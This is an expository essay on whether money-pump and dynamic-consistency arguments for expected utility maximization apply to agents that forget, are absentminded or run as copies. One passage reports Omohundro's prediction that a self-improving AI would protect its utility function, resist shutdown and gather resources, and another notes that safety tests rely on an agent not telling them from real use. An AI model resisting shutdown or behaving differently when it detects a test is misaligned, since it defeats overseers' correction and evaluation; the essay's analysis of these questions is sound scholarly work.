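# Do coherence arguments for expected utility maximization hold for agents that forget or are copied?

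## The coherence argument and the kind of agent it describes

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of choice under uncertainty in economics, and philosophers and AI researchers use it too. An expected utility maximizer gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Coherence arguments are arguments that an agent that violates the theory's axioms can end up worse off by its own standards and gain nothing in return. Economists and philosophers mostly offer them as claims about what rationality requires. Since about 2007, some writers on AI safety have used them to predict that sufficiently capable AI systems will be expected utility maximizers, largely regardless of how people build them.

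The arguments usually concern a single agent that remembers its past, but a program can lose its memory between tasks, meet the same situation twice without being able to tell, or run as many copies at once. Whether the prediction extends to such agents depends on where the reasoning behind it assumes memory and a single agent.

### The four axioms and what follows from them

The averaging is easiest to see with money. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), takes a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected utility theory puts utilities in place of the pounds, since people care about more than money, and the agent's own degrees of belief in place of the objective chances, since agents seldom know those. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

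EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in *s*, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state.

It is not obvious why anyone should choose that way. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer that starts from preferences. They imposed four conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B, and A ≻ B means it strictly prefers A. The lottery pA + (1−p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise, with p strictly between 0 and 1.

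- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C, for every p and every C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it looks, because it rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. Someone torn between two very different jobs may have no preference either way, and may still have none after one employer adds a small raise. If they had been indifferent between the jobs, the raise would have settled the choice, so their ranking has a gap. Continuity rules out being absolutist about risk. An agent violates it if they would pay a penny to escape any chance of some disaster, however tiny the chance.

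Independence matters most because it lets probabilities enter as plain multipliers. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with an adapted version of the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment in the psychology of choice. Most subjects prefer a certain million dollars to a 90% chance of five million, but prefer a 45% chance of five million to a 50% chance of one million. The second choice is the first preceded by a coin toss that leaves the subject with nothing half the time and otherwise lets them play the first game, so independence requires the same preference in both. If the utility of nothing is zero, the popular answer to the first question implies u(1 million) > 0.9 × u(5 million). The popular answer to the second implies 0.45 × u(5 million) > 0.5 × u(1 million), which rearranges to 0.9 × u(5 million) > u(1 million)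 and contradicts the first inequality.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries meets all four conditions if and only if there is some utility function such that A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as much expected utility as B. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. This representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet the conditions behaves *as if* it maximized expected utility. It does not imply that the agent has numbers in its head or calculates anything. Bales deliberately adopts this weak reading, which is enough for predicting behavior.

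The theorem also doesn't imply that any actual agent meets the axioms, or that an agent would be worse off if it didn't. It involves no trades, losses or passage of time. The agent ranks complete lotteries all at once, so it has nothing to remember or forget. If memory matters to the coherence argument, it matters because of what we add to the theorem to get from preferences to losses.

The conclusion also doesn't specify the utility function. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), Katja Grace repeats AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's point that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because some utility function ranks exactly that history above all others. A robot that lies on the ground twitching could be maximizing a utility function that ranks that exact sequence of twitches highest. So the prediction that an AI will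 maximize expected utility has little content without a guess about what sort of thing it will want.

### The inference to AI

The argument about AI joins the theorem to two further claims. Its steps are these:

1. An agent that violates any of the axioms is open to a series of choices, each acceptable to it, that ends in a certain loss.
2. Capable AI systems will not be open to such losses, because they will avoid them or because the processes that produce capable systems will strip them out.
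3. So capable AI systems will satisfy the axioms, and by the representation theorem they will behave as expected utility maximizers.

Bales calls the first claim Exploitability and the second Avoidance. The worry about twitching robots applies to a third premise, Informativeness, which is that knowing that an AI is an expected utility maximizer helps to predict what it will do.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, seems to have been the first to combine these ideas. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work in microeconomics. Omohundro gave a short version of the reasoning in a talk the following year, published as a transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will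 travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever getting anywhere better by their own standards. Competitors in a market have a reason to find such weaknesses and take money from people who have them, and natural selection works on animals in a similar way. Both pressures act only on weaknesses that somebody currently exploits. Omohundro argued that an AI that can inspect and rewrite itself will instead consider every weakness it might have, and will remove them all if that does not take too many resources. According to the talk, such a system will therefore protect its utility function from change, resist anyone who tries to switch it off, and gather resources, even if it cares only about chess.

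Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem does not show that an agent that violates its axioms is liable to loss, although Omohundro presented this liability as part of the expected utility theorem. Showing it takes separate arguments, which have their own assumptions. The main ones are money pumps, which are series of trades that leave the agent paying for something it could have kept for free.

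Yudkowsky's essay gives the best-known popular version of the argument. Someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion can pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then make two free swaps and end up with the mushroom slice again, a penny poorer. Yudkowsky presents a series of such cases as glimpses of a large family of theorems that all support expected utility, but concedes in a footnote that none of the demonstrations is really a proof. On Yudkowsky's understanding, the real argument for weighting outcomes by probabilities is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, any rule for acting on observations either matches what a Bayesian with some prior would do or does strictly worse than some Bayesian rule. The theorem concerns whole rules, fixed in advance for every observation, while the pizza example concerns a person who accepts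 one trade after another. That difference could matter a good deal for an agent with a bad memory.

Yudkowsky was more careful about the second step than the slogan version of the argument suggests. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, claims that strong and general optimization should remove any violation so easy to compute that humans could predict it. A system might still appear coherent to people while violating the axioms in ways too subtle for them to notice.

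Grace weakens the inference further, to the claim that agents face some pressure to become coherent. Being vulnerable to losses changes an agent only if roughly these four conditions hold: the agent can detect the flaw, the realistic losses are large enough to be worth attention, the prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. The pressure may often be too weak to matter.

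Bales rejects both premises as they stand. No one has produced an argument from certain loss for continuity. The penny-payer above pays a fixed price to escape an arbitrarily small risk, which may be odd but is not a guaranteed loss. Full immunity also takes computation and effort that could go into other abilities, while the threat it guards against may never arise. Bales points out that company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member's own preferences are in order, yet companies survive in competitive markets. According to Bales, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no argument from certain loss supports a different axiom, completeness, when the subject is AI. An agent with gaps in its ranking can stay safe by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This rule works well for an agent that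 remembers what it turned down. Bales suspects that completeness survives, at least for the purpose of modeling behavior.

### Decision trees and what an agent knows at each point

Game theory has an exact language for what an agent remembers. A decision tree starts from a single point and branches whenever the agent or chance makes a move. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome with a utility. An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it is at one of them. Here is a small example, with utilities at the ends of the branches:

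```
fair coin
├─ heads  (the agent sees heads)
│    ├─ stop ................ 2
│    └─ go on, then guess     [G]
│         ├─ "heads" ........ 3
│         └─ "tails" ........ 0
└─ tails  (the agent sees tails)
     ├─ stop ................ 2
     └─ go on, then guess     [G]
          ├─ "heads" ........ 0
          └─ "tails" ........ 3
```

The agent sees how the coin lands, then can either stop and collect 2 or go on and guess the result, collecting 3 if it is right. If it remembers the result, it can simply go on, name the right side and collect 3. But if it has forgotten the result by the time it has to guess, the two points marked G belong to one information set.

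A plan fixes an action, or a probability for each action, at every information set. It cannot prescribe different guesses at the two points marked G, because the agent would not know which instruction applied. That leaves the forgetful agent with plans like these:

| Plan | If heads | If tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always go on, guess "heads" | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
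| Go on after heads, stop after tails, guess "heads" | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The last plan and its mirror image tie for ex ante optimal, meaning they have the highest expected utility as judged before anything has happened. Under the last plan, the agent goes on only after heads, so reaching the guess is itself evidence about the coin and partly substitutes for memory.

An agent has perfect recall if at every decision it remembers all it knew and did before. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal test, which lists, for each decision point, the sequence of information sets the agent has passed through and the actions it has taken. If every point in an information set has the same sequence, the agent has perfect recall there. At G the sequences differ, because one includes seeing heads and the other seeing tails, and the agent has forgotten which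 it saw.

Game theorists have had the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall since Harold Kuhn drew it in 1953, and then mostly left imperfect recall alone. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, took it up again and found that several things which make no difference under perfect recall suddenly do. The most important concerns the moment of action. With perfect recall, a plan that is best at the start is still best at every information set the agent reaches while carrying it out. Economists call this dynamic consistency. Without perfect recall it can fail, and the coin tree is a case of the kind Piccione and Rubinstein describe. Suppose the coin lands tails. The best plan now has the agent stop and take 2. Looking only at what lies ahead, the agent would rather go on and guess "tails", for 3. (Whether it could pull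 this off is another matter, because the agent that arrives at the guess will not remember having changed its mind.)

These problems don't come from strange preferences. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the agent's preferences over lotteries on final outcomes satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Such an agent has a utility function over outcomes, but the next step that looks best to it can still differ from the one its best plan prescribes.

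### Three departures from the usual agent

The agent in the coin tree forgets how the coin landed, which is the mildest departure from the standard model. It still always knows which stage it has reached, and no information set occurs more than once in a single run.

An absentminded agent can face the same information set twice in one course of events, like a motorist who comes to a highway exit and cannot tell whether an identical one has already gone by. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this need not involve memory loss in the ordinary sense, since a driver may have a perfect picture of every intersection so far and still fail to work out that this is the seventeenth. The essential feature is that a single instruction governs both occasions. This makes a formal difference to whether randomizing can help, which Piccione and Rubinstein credit to the mathematician John Isbell's 1957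 work. An agent without absentmindedness always has some nonrandom plan that does at least as well as any plan that randomizes along the way, but an absentminded agent can do strictly better by tossing a coin at each decision than by taking any fixed action, because the coin gives it a chance of doing different things on the two occasions.

The remaining departure is several copies acting at once. Each copy lacks information that another may have, even though none has forgotten anything, and identical copies in identical rooms cannot tell which copy they are. Isbell interpreted imperfect recall in roughly this way, as the situation of an organization whose many agents have the same interests, act at different points, and carry out instructions from a common source. Tewolde and colleagues likewise treat a team that cannot communicate as one player with imperfect recall. One can even model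 two simultaneous copies as an absentminded agent by placing one copy's decision point below the other's in a tree and putting both in the same information set. This works only if the copies share one payoff. If each copy cares only about its own winnings, they are two players, and the mathematics does not require either to count the other's losses as its own.

These cases are less unusual for software than for people. Tewolde and colleagues give reasons to want an AI agent to have imperfect recall. A simulated safety test is informative only if the agent cannot tell it from real use, which requires the agent to forget whether it has been in the simulation before. A medical system that screens blood donors might have to delete what it learned about everyone it rejected.

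When an agent may face the same choice again, or copies of it may face the choice in parallel, it matters what the agent assumes about those other occasions. Two theories of rational choice disagree about this. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes, holding fixed what the agent's other selves or copies do. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what the agent would expect on learning that it does it, including that its copies do it too. Suppose two copies each choose between taking 1 for themselves and giving 3 to the other, and each cares only about its own total. Each should take the 1 under CDT, because that adds 1 to its total whatever the other copy does. Each should give under EDT, because a copy that learns it gives expects the other to give as well, and so expects 3, whereas a copy that learns it takes expects only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein describe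 the same two assumptions for a single absentminded agent, without using the names CDT and EDT. The agent may treat its behavior on other visits to the information set as fixed whatever it does now, or it may suppose that it would adopt the same rule on those visits as it adopts now. They find some appeal in both assumptions and think neither is valid everywhere. Bales sets the dispute between CDT and EDT aside as largely independent of the coherence argument, which is reasonable for one agent with a working memory but much less so for an agent with copies.

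Even very simple coherence results make assumptions about what the agent knows. The agent in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, picks an action at each moment, and its choice may depend on the time and the current state of the world. It needs no record of its past, because the current state and action determine what happens next. But it must know the time and the current state, and an absentminded agent may know neither.

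The argument that capable AI will behave as an expected utility maximizer starts from the claim that violating an axiom exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss. It then claims that capable agents avoid such losses, or that training and self-modification remove them. Which of these steps depend on memory, or on the assumption that there is only one agent?

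## How money-pump and dynamic-consistency arguments work

Starting with an agent that has perfect recall and knows in advance which offers are coming helps show where memory enters the argument. A convincing money pump needs this foreknowledge because anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do, and such a loss isn't evidence that their preferences are at fault.

### Cyclic preferences

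Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) starts with an example from 1955. A candidate for a university post compares three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. They prefer full to associate and associate to assistant, since each step up in prestige costs them only $500. But they prefer assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up.

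The candidate holds an offer of the full professorship. The candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant professorship, another $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and a final $20 to get the full professorship back. The candidate now has the original offer but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades. The argument assumes only that someone who prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, so they would still prefer X after paying a small enough amount for it.

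This candidate is myopic: they treat each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead they know that all three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the trading. They can then use backward induction, which means working out what they would do at the last choice and reasoning back from there. They would accept the third offer and end up with the full professorship and $60 less. So the second offer is a choice between that and keeping the assistant professorship with $20 less. They prefer the assistant professorship, so they would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore gets them the assistant professorship for $20, which they prefer to what they have. They accept it and refuse the second, so they pay only once and are not money-pumped.

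Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way around this. If the trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in all, then refusing gains the agent nothing, and by backward induction it should accept every time. But this reasoning relies on predictions about what the agent would do after refusing offers it should have accepted. Dougherty (2014) points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that an agent that has just made two mistakes in a row might reasonably doubt that it will make the third choice correctly.

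Gustafsson's preferred version, which comes from joint work with Rabinowicz, avoids the difficulty by asking for the money first. With the dean's contracts it looks like this:

```
offer 1: pay $20 to settle on the full professorship
├─ accept ................. full professorship, $20 poorer
└─ refuse
     offer 2: swap it for the associate professorship, free
     ├─ accept ............ associate professorship
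     └─ refuse
          offer 3: swap it for the assistant professorship, free
          ├─ accept ....... assistant professorship
          └─ refuse ....... full professorship
```

At offer 3, the candidate would take the assistant professorship. Refusing offer 2 would therefore lead to the assistant professorship, and they prefer the associate professorship, so they would accept offer 2. So at offer 1 they are choosing between the associate professorship and the full professorship with $20 less. They pay the $20, even though refusing all three offers would have left them with both the full professorship and the $20.

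Here the recommended choice ends the game at once, so the candidate needs to trust their future judgment only at points they could reach without making a mistake. Suppose they could reach offer 3 that way. They would then choose sensibly and take the assistant professorship. But they could have foreseen this at offer 2, so refusing offer 2 was a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. They can therefore reach offer 3 only by making a mistake. The same reasoning one step earlier shows that refusing offer 1 is also a mistake. Gustafsson raises the payment above a million dollars by making the sequence longer, provided that small uniform additions of money don't change the agent's rankings.

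Dougherty's own money pump doesn't use backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and owns a pint of each. For a small fee each, she can swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. Each swap improves her position whatever she does about the other two, but after all three she again has a pint of each and less money. The argument requires that her taste in flavors doesn't depend on how much ice cream she has, and that her decision about one swap doesn't cause her decisions about the others. If accepting the first swap would make her accept them all, and refusing it would make her refuse them all, she should compare three swaps with none and refuse. An evidential decision theorist would presumably also require that the decisions not be correlated.

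### A pump for independence

The money-pump argument for Independence requires a chance event as well as a series of choices. Gustafsson gives a simple example of preferences that violate Independence. Someone prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million because they don't want to risk getting nothing. But they prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since they might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. As in the Allais paradox, the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing instead.

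We can spread the second choice over time with a die and a coin. The agent starts with a ticket that entitles it to a coin toss for $3 million if the die shows 1 to 4, and to nothing otherwise. If the agent makes no trades, it has a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Before the roll, somebody offers to make the ticket final for $1,000, which would rule out exchanging it later. If the agent declines and the die shows 1 to 4, it can exchange the coin toss for a certain $1 million.

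```
before the roll
├─ pay $1,000 to make the ticket final
│    ├─ die shows 1–4 .... coin toss for $3 million, less $1,000
│    └─ die shows 5–6 .... nothing, less $1,000
└─ pay nothing
     ├─ die shows 1–4
     │    ├─ keep the coin toss ... $3 million or nothing
     │    └─ exchange it .......... $1 million
     └─ die shows 5–6 .... nothing
```

Assume the agent prefers the $3 million gamble strongly enough that paying $1,000 doesn't reverse the preference. Before the die roll, its favorite plan is to pay nothing and keep the coin toss. If the die then shows 1 to 4, the agent would rather have the million. The outcome depends on how the agent deals with its own later choices.

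A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will follow through. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and picks the best option given those predictions. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out, even at points where it would have chosen differently without the plan.

| Chooser | Before the roll | If the die shows 1–4 | Prospect as seen from the start |
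|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | pays nothing, intending to keep the coin toss | takes the million | two-in-three chance of $1 million |
| Sophisticated | pays $1,000 | has no choice left | one-in-three chance of $3 million, less $1,000 for certain |
| Resolute | pays nothing, intending to keep the coin toss | keeps the coin toss | one-in-three chance of $3 million |

The naive chooser pays nothing in this tree, but it ends up with the prospect it liked least at the start. With a small change to the tree, it also pays to change its mind. Suppose it starts with a ticket for $1 million if the die shows 1 to 4. Before the roll, it pays $1,000 to trade this for the coin-toss ticket. If the die shows 1 to 4, it pays another $1,000 to trade back, which leaves it $2,000 worse off than if it had kept its original ticket. If the die shows 5 or 6, it is $1,000 worse off.

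The sophisticated chooser foresees the reversal and pays to prevent it. Whatever the results of the die and the coin, it ends up with $1,000 less than if it had declined the offer and then kept the coin toss. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2010) describes the same behavior with numbers close to those of the Allais paradox. A ball is drawn from an urn of 100 balls, numbered 1 to 100. The agent can settle immediately for $900,000 if the number is 11 or lower and $1 million otherwise. Or it can wait, in which case it gets $1 million if the number is above 11, and otherwise chooses between a certain $1 million and a bet that pays $5 million on ten of the eleven balls and nothing on the other. At the start, the agent prefers to wait and then take the certain million. But it foresees that it would take the bet instead, so it settles, and in 11% of cases gets $100,000 less than if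 it had waited and taken the certain million. Such agents may even turn down free information when doing so limits their later choices.

An expected utility maximizer doesn't have this problem in either tree. If the certain million has more utility than the coin toss, it still does when both utilities are multiplied by two-thirds, so the maximizer plans from the beginning to take the million.

### Where separability comes in

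Both pumps rely on predicting the agent's later choices from its preferences over what is still available. Gustafsson states the underlying assumption explicitly as decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a decision point depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can reach from there.

The professorship tree uses separability at offer 3, where the candidate takes the assistant professorship because they prefer it to the full professorship, regardless of the two offers they have already refused. The same reasoning applies at offer 2. The die tree uses separability after the roll, when the agent compares the million with the coin toss as it would if there had never been a die. Without separability, neither prediction follows, so backward induction cannot start.

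Separability also supports an argument for independence that doesn't require a trader. Suppose the agent chooses between X and Y if an event with probability p happens, and gets Z if it doesn't.

1. By dynamic consistency, the agent prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z at the start exactly when it prefers X to Y after the event.
2. By separability, its preference after the event doesn't depend on Z, and is the one it would have if X and Y were all there was to choose from.
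3. So it prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z exactly when it prefers X to Y, which gives independence.

The argument also assumes that the agent treats a two-stage lottery like a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. Siniscalchi gives a version for events without known probabilities. Its conclusion is the sure-thing principle, which says that a preference between two bets can't depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same. Keeping the popular answers to the Allais paradox requires giving up one of the assumptions. Naive and sophisticated choosers give up dynamic consistency, while resolute choosers give up separability.

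### Do past risks still count?

The best-known defenders of giving up separability are the philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina, who made his case in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). On Machina's view, a risk the agent has run remains part of its experience even if the bad outcome didn't happen. The agent in the die tree preferred the $3 million gamble as a whole, including the one-in-three chance of being knocked out by the die, so ignoring that chance after the roll would mean evaluating a different gamble from the one it took.

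In a non-monetary example from Machina, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The coin favors Abigail. If the mother now considered only what lies ahead, she would be in the same position as before and would want to toss again. Most people think she should give Abigail the treat.

Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, turn this outlook into a rule. After an event, the agent ranks its options by which one it would have wanted for that event at the start, with the rest of its plan unchanged. In the die tree, the agent compares a one-in-three chance of $3 million with a two-in-three chance of $1 million, even though the die has already shown a 3, and it keeps the coin toss.

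Their example is an investor who chooses between a wind farm and a nuclear reactor after a presidential election. After a Republican victory, she might prefer whichever she would have built after a Democratic one. Her choice then depends on what she would have done in an event that didn't happen.

Under this rule, the investor never wants to abandon a plan that was best at the start, but she can also get stuck with one that wasn't. Suppose she likes a reactor in both events best, a wind farm in both next, and any mixture least. If she plans to build the wind farm whatever happens, she has no reason to switch after either result, because switching would give her a mixture. Grant and colleagues show that sticking to a consistent plan guarantees the best result only if her preferences rule out such cases, a condition they call decomposability. This condition is weaker than the sure-thing principle,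 so some agents can violate expected utility theory and still meet it.

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops sounding plausible once somebody explains how it works. One possibility is that the agent acts against its own preference, keeping the coin toss after the roll even though it then prefers the million, all things considered. If the description of the outcomes already includes everything the agent cares about, this looks irrational. The plan was worth adopting because it beat the alternatives available at the start, but the agent now has an alternative it likes better.

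An agent might follow its plan because adopting the plan changes its preferences. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the money-pump argument, because the agent escapes only by giving up the preferences that the argument targets. The agent might also make itself unable to deviate, as Odysseus does when he is tied to the mast. But the ability to bind itself is an extra option that belongs in the tree as another branch, and the trader can make that branch expensive. Under a weaker rule, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This rule doesn't help in the trees above, because the agent does prefer to deviate, but it would block one of Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for completeness.

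A more promising defense is that the agent cares about keeping to its plans, or about not being pumped. Some authors describe this as a preference about preferences, but Gustafsson sees no reason to separate it from the agent's other preferences. He objects that it makes no sense to care about such things for their own sake, because the missed opportunity is a sunk cost by the time the agent has to choose. He thinks the mother's case is different because a treat that Abigail gets by a fair toss is a different outcome from one she gets through favoritism. The mother's preference is about an outcome that is still ahead, so she doesn't violate separability.

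This reply depends on a judgment about which differences between outcomes it is reasonable to care about, one that allows fairness but excludes loyalty to an old plan. Gustafsson admits that such a restriction goes beyond purely formal decision theory, but some restriction is necessary. If any difference could count, even the candidate with cyclic preferences could claim that a full professorship for $20 is worse when they could have had it for free, and no behavior would violate the axioms.

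For the prediction about AI, the more important question is whether resolute agents lose money. Gustafsson says he is defending money-pump arguments, which are about what is rational, not money pumps as a practical way to exploit people. Arif Ahmed proposed that agents with cyclic preferences should avoid, where they can, any option that might lead to an outcome they would never have picked from the full list of plans. He defended this rule by arguing that agents who follow it escape exploitation even if their preferences are irrational. Gustafsson calls that defense irrelevant to what rationality requires, but he also constructs a more complicated pump intended to exploit these agents.

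Ahmed's point is highly relevant to the claim that training or competition will remove whatever makes a system lose. A resolute agent in the die tree violates independence but loses nothing, so training has nothing to correct there. Gustafsson's point about changed preferences partly carries over, since an agent that rewrites its preferences whenever it adopts a plan is at least changing under pressure. But it may change them differently for each tree, which is far from acquiring one utility function for all of them.

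### When tastes change

Preferences stay fixed in all of these pumps, but economists also study a more familiar kind of inconsistency in which preferences change. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers a consumer with a fixed stock of goods to use up over a period. At each moment the consumer picks the plan with the highest total satisfaction, with satisfaction at each date weighted according to how far away it is. As time passes, each future date gets closer, so its weight changes.

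Suppose the weights are 1 for now, 0.6 for a year from now and 0.5 for two years from now. The consumer can have 10 units of satisfaction in one year or 15 in two. Today the earlier option is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6 and the later one 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, so the consumer plans to wait. A year later the options are worth 10 × 1 = 10 and 15 × 0.6 = 9, so the consumer no longer wants to wait. Strotz proved that the only weights that rule out such reversals have the form k^t for a delay of t years, which means they fall by the same proportion with each further year.

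A consumer who doesn't notice the problem keeps making plans and breaking them, and Strotz calls such people spendthrifts. One who does notice can commit in advance, even at a cost. Strotz, for example, took his academic salary in twelve installments instead of nine, although nine would have earned him interest. Where commitment isn't possible, the consumer can use sophisticated choice, which Strotz describes as looking for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

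An agent can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms at every moment and still be exploited if its preferences change between moments. Strotz's consumer may have consistent preferences at any one moment, but a trader could charge a small fee today to swap the 10 units due in one year for 15 due in two, and another fee next year to swap them back.

Strotz concluded that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compared them to a family of brothers in which the eldest always decides how to divide the income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies. Later economists built on this idea by modeling the person at each date as a separate player in a game.

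That model raises the question of whether anyone is to blame when the selves do badly together. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, yet nobody concludes that either is irrational. The philosopher Brian Hedden used this comparison to defend agents that fall for money pumps. Gustafsson replies that in his pumps all the selves want the same thing and each knows exactly what the earlier ones chose, so they should have no trouble coordinating. This reply works only if the agent has stable preferences and a good memory.

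### Optimal plans under perfect recall

For an expected utility maximizer with perfect recall, planning ahead and deciding along the way lead to the same result. *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997) gives the standard definition of dynamic consistency. A plan is dynamically consistent if, at every information set the agent may reach while following it, no other plan has higher expected utility given the agent's beliefs at that point. The agent derives those beliefs from the plan and the chance probabilities by Bayes' rule. Under perfect recall, a plan is ex ante optimal if and only if it is dynamically consistent.

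To see why an optimal plan must be consistent, take a plan b and an information set X that it reaches with probability P(X). Suppose another plan b′ would do better from X onward. The agent could then follow b everywhere else and switch to b′ once it reached X, and its expected utility at the start would rise by

P(X) · (E[u | X, b′] − E[u | X, b]),

where E[u | X, b] is the expected utility of following b from X onward. So b wasn't optimal in the first place.

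In the coin-guessing game, an agent that remembers how the coin landed can improve on the plan "stop after heads; after tails, go on and guess tails", which has an expected utility of 2.5. After heads, going on and guessing heads would bring 3 instead of 2. Heads has a probability of ½, so this change raises the plan's expected utility by ½, to 3.

The converse holds because an agent with perfect recall always remembers the information set at which it made its first choice. Its instructions for what follows one such set therefore never apply after another. This makes the plan's expected utility a probability-weighted sum of separate parts, one for each first information set, plus a term for the cases where the agent never gets to choose. A plan that is best in every part is then best overall. The agent with the die can't reason this way, because it doesn't value a gamble as a sum over its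 branches.

Under perfect recall, a plan can be checked one decision at a time. If the agent can't gain by changing its action at any single information set, including those the plan would never reach, then the plan is optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the "no single improvement" property. Battigalli explains that an agent that departs from its plan may need to act differently later for the departure to pay off, and that an agent with perfect recall can do so because it remembers departing. An agent that forgets may arrive at an information set where its old instructions still apply, and the equivalence between optimal and consistent plans can then fail.

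## Money pumps against agents that forget earlier trades

The money pumps for cyclic preferences and for independence work on an agent with perfect memory. The pump for completeness is easy to avoid for an agent that remembers its earlier trades, but may not be for one that forgets them.

Elliott Thornley describes this pump in *There are no coherence theorems*. An agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg or taking one away doesn't change that, so its preferences have a gap. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with a dollar less A−. The agent starts with A. It prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them.

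```
offer 1: swap the egg for the album, free
├─ refuse ................ egg (A)
└─ accept
     offer 2: swap the album for the egg, and pay $1
     ├─ refuse ........... album (B)
     └─ accept ........... egg, $1 poorer (A−)
```

The agent's preferences permit it to accept both offers but don't require it to. If it accepts both, it pays a dollar to get back the egg it started with. It could just as well stop after trading for the album.

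To avoid the money pump, Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up the egg for the album may keep the album, but it may not take A−. Thornley shows that this rule never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that the agent has transitive preferences, knows which trades are coming, and uses backward induction. Suppose the agent gives up A to reach a choice between B and C. The rule could make it act against a preference only by excluding B as worse than A and leaving C, when C is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead wouldn't have given up A.

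### The same trades without a record

If the agent's memory is wiped between the two offers, it knows at each offer what may still follow but not what came before. It also can't keep a copy of the whole decision tree, because it could then work out what it must have turned down. At offer 2, it holds an album and can have an egg for a dollar. To apply Thornley's rule, it would need to know that it once had the egg for nothing.

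If the agent settles such choices by tossing a coin, it ends up with A− one time in four. The trader can also keep offering the album for free whenever the agent holds the egg, and the egg for a dollar whenever it holds the album. Over a hundred offers, the trader makes about $25 on average. An agent that remembered its earlier trades and followed the rule would swap at most once and never pay.

A forgetful agent that looks ahead can protect itself from the two-offer version by refusing offer 1, since it can see that it might later pay to get the egg back. Gustafsson has a stronger pump that makes the agent pay for this kind of caution. With the egg and the album it looks like this:

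```
offer 1: pay $1 to settle on the egg
├─ accept ................ egg, $1 poorer
└─ refuse
     offer 2: pay $2 to settle on the egg
     ├─ accept ........... egg, $2 poorer
     └─ refuse
          offer 3: swap the egg for the album, free
          ├─ accept ...... album
          └─ refuse
               offer 4: swap the egg for the album, and pay $1
               ├─ accept . album, $1 poorer
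               └─ refuse . egg
```

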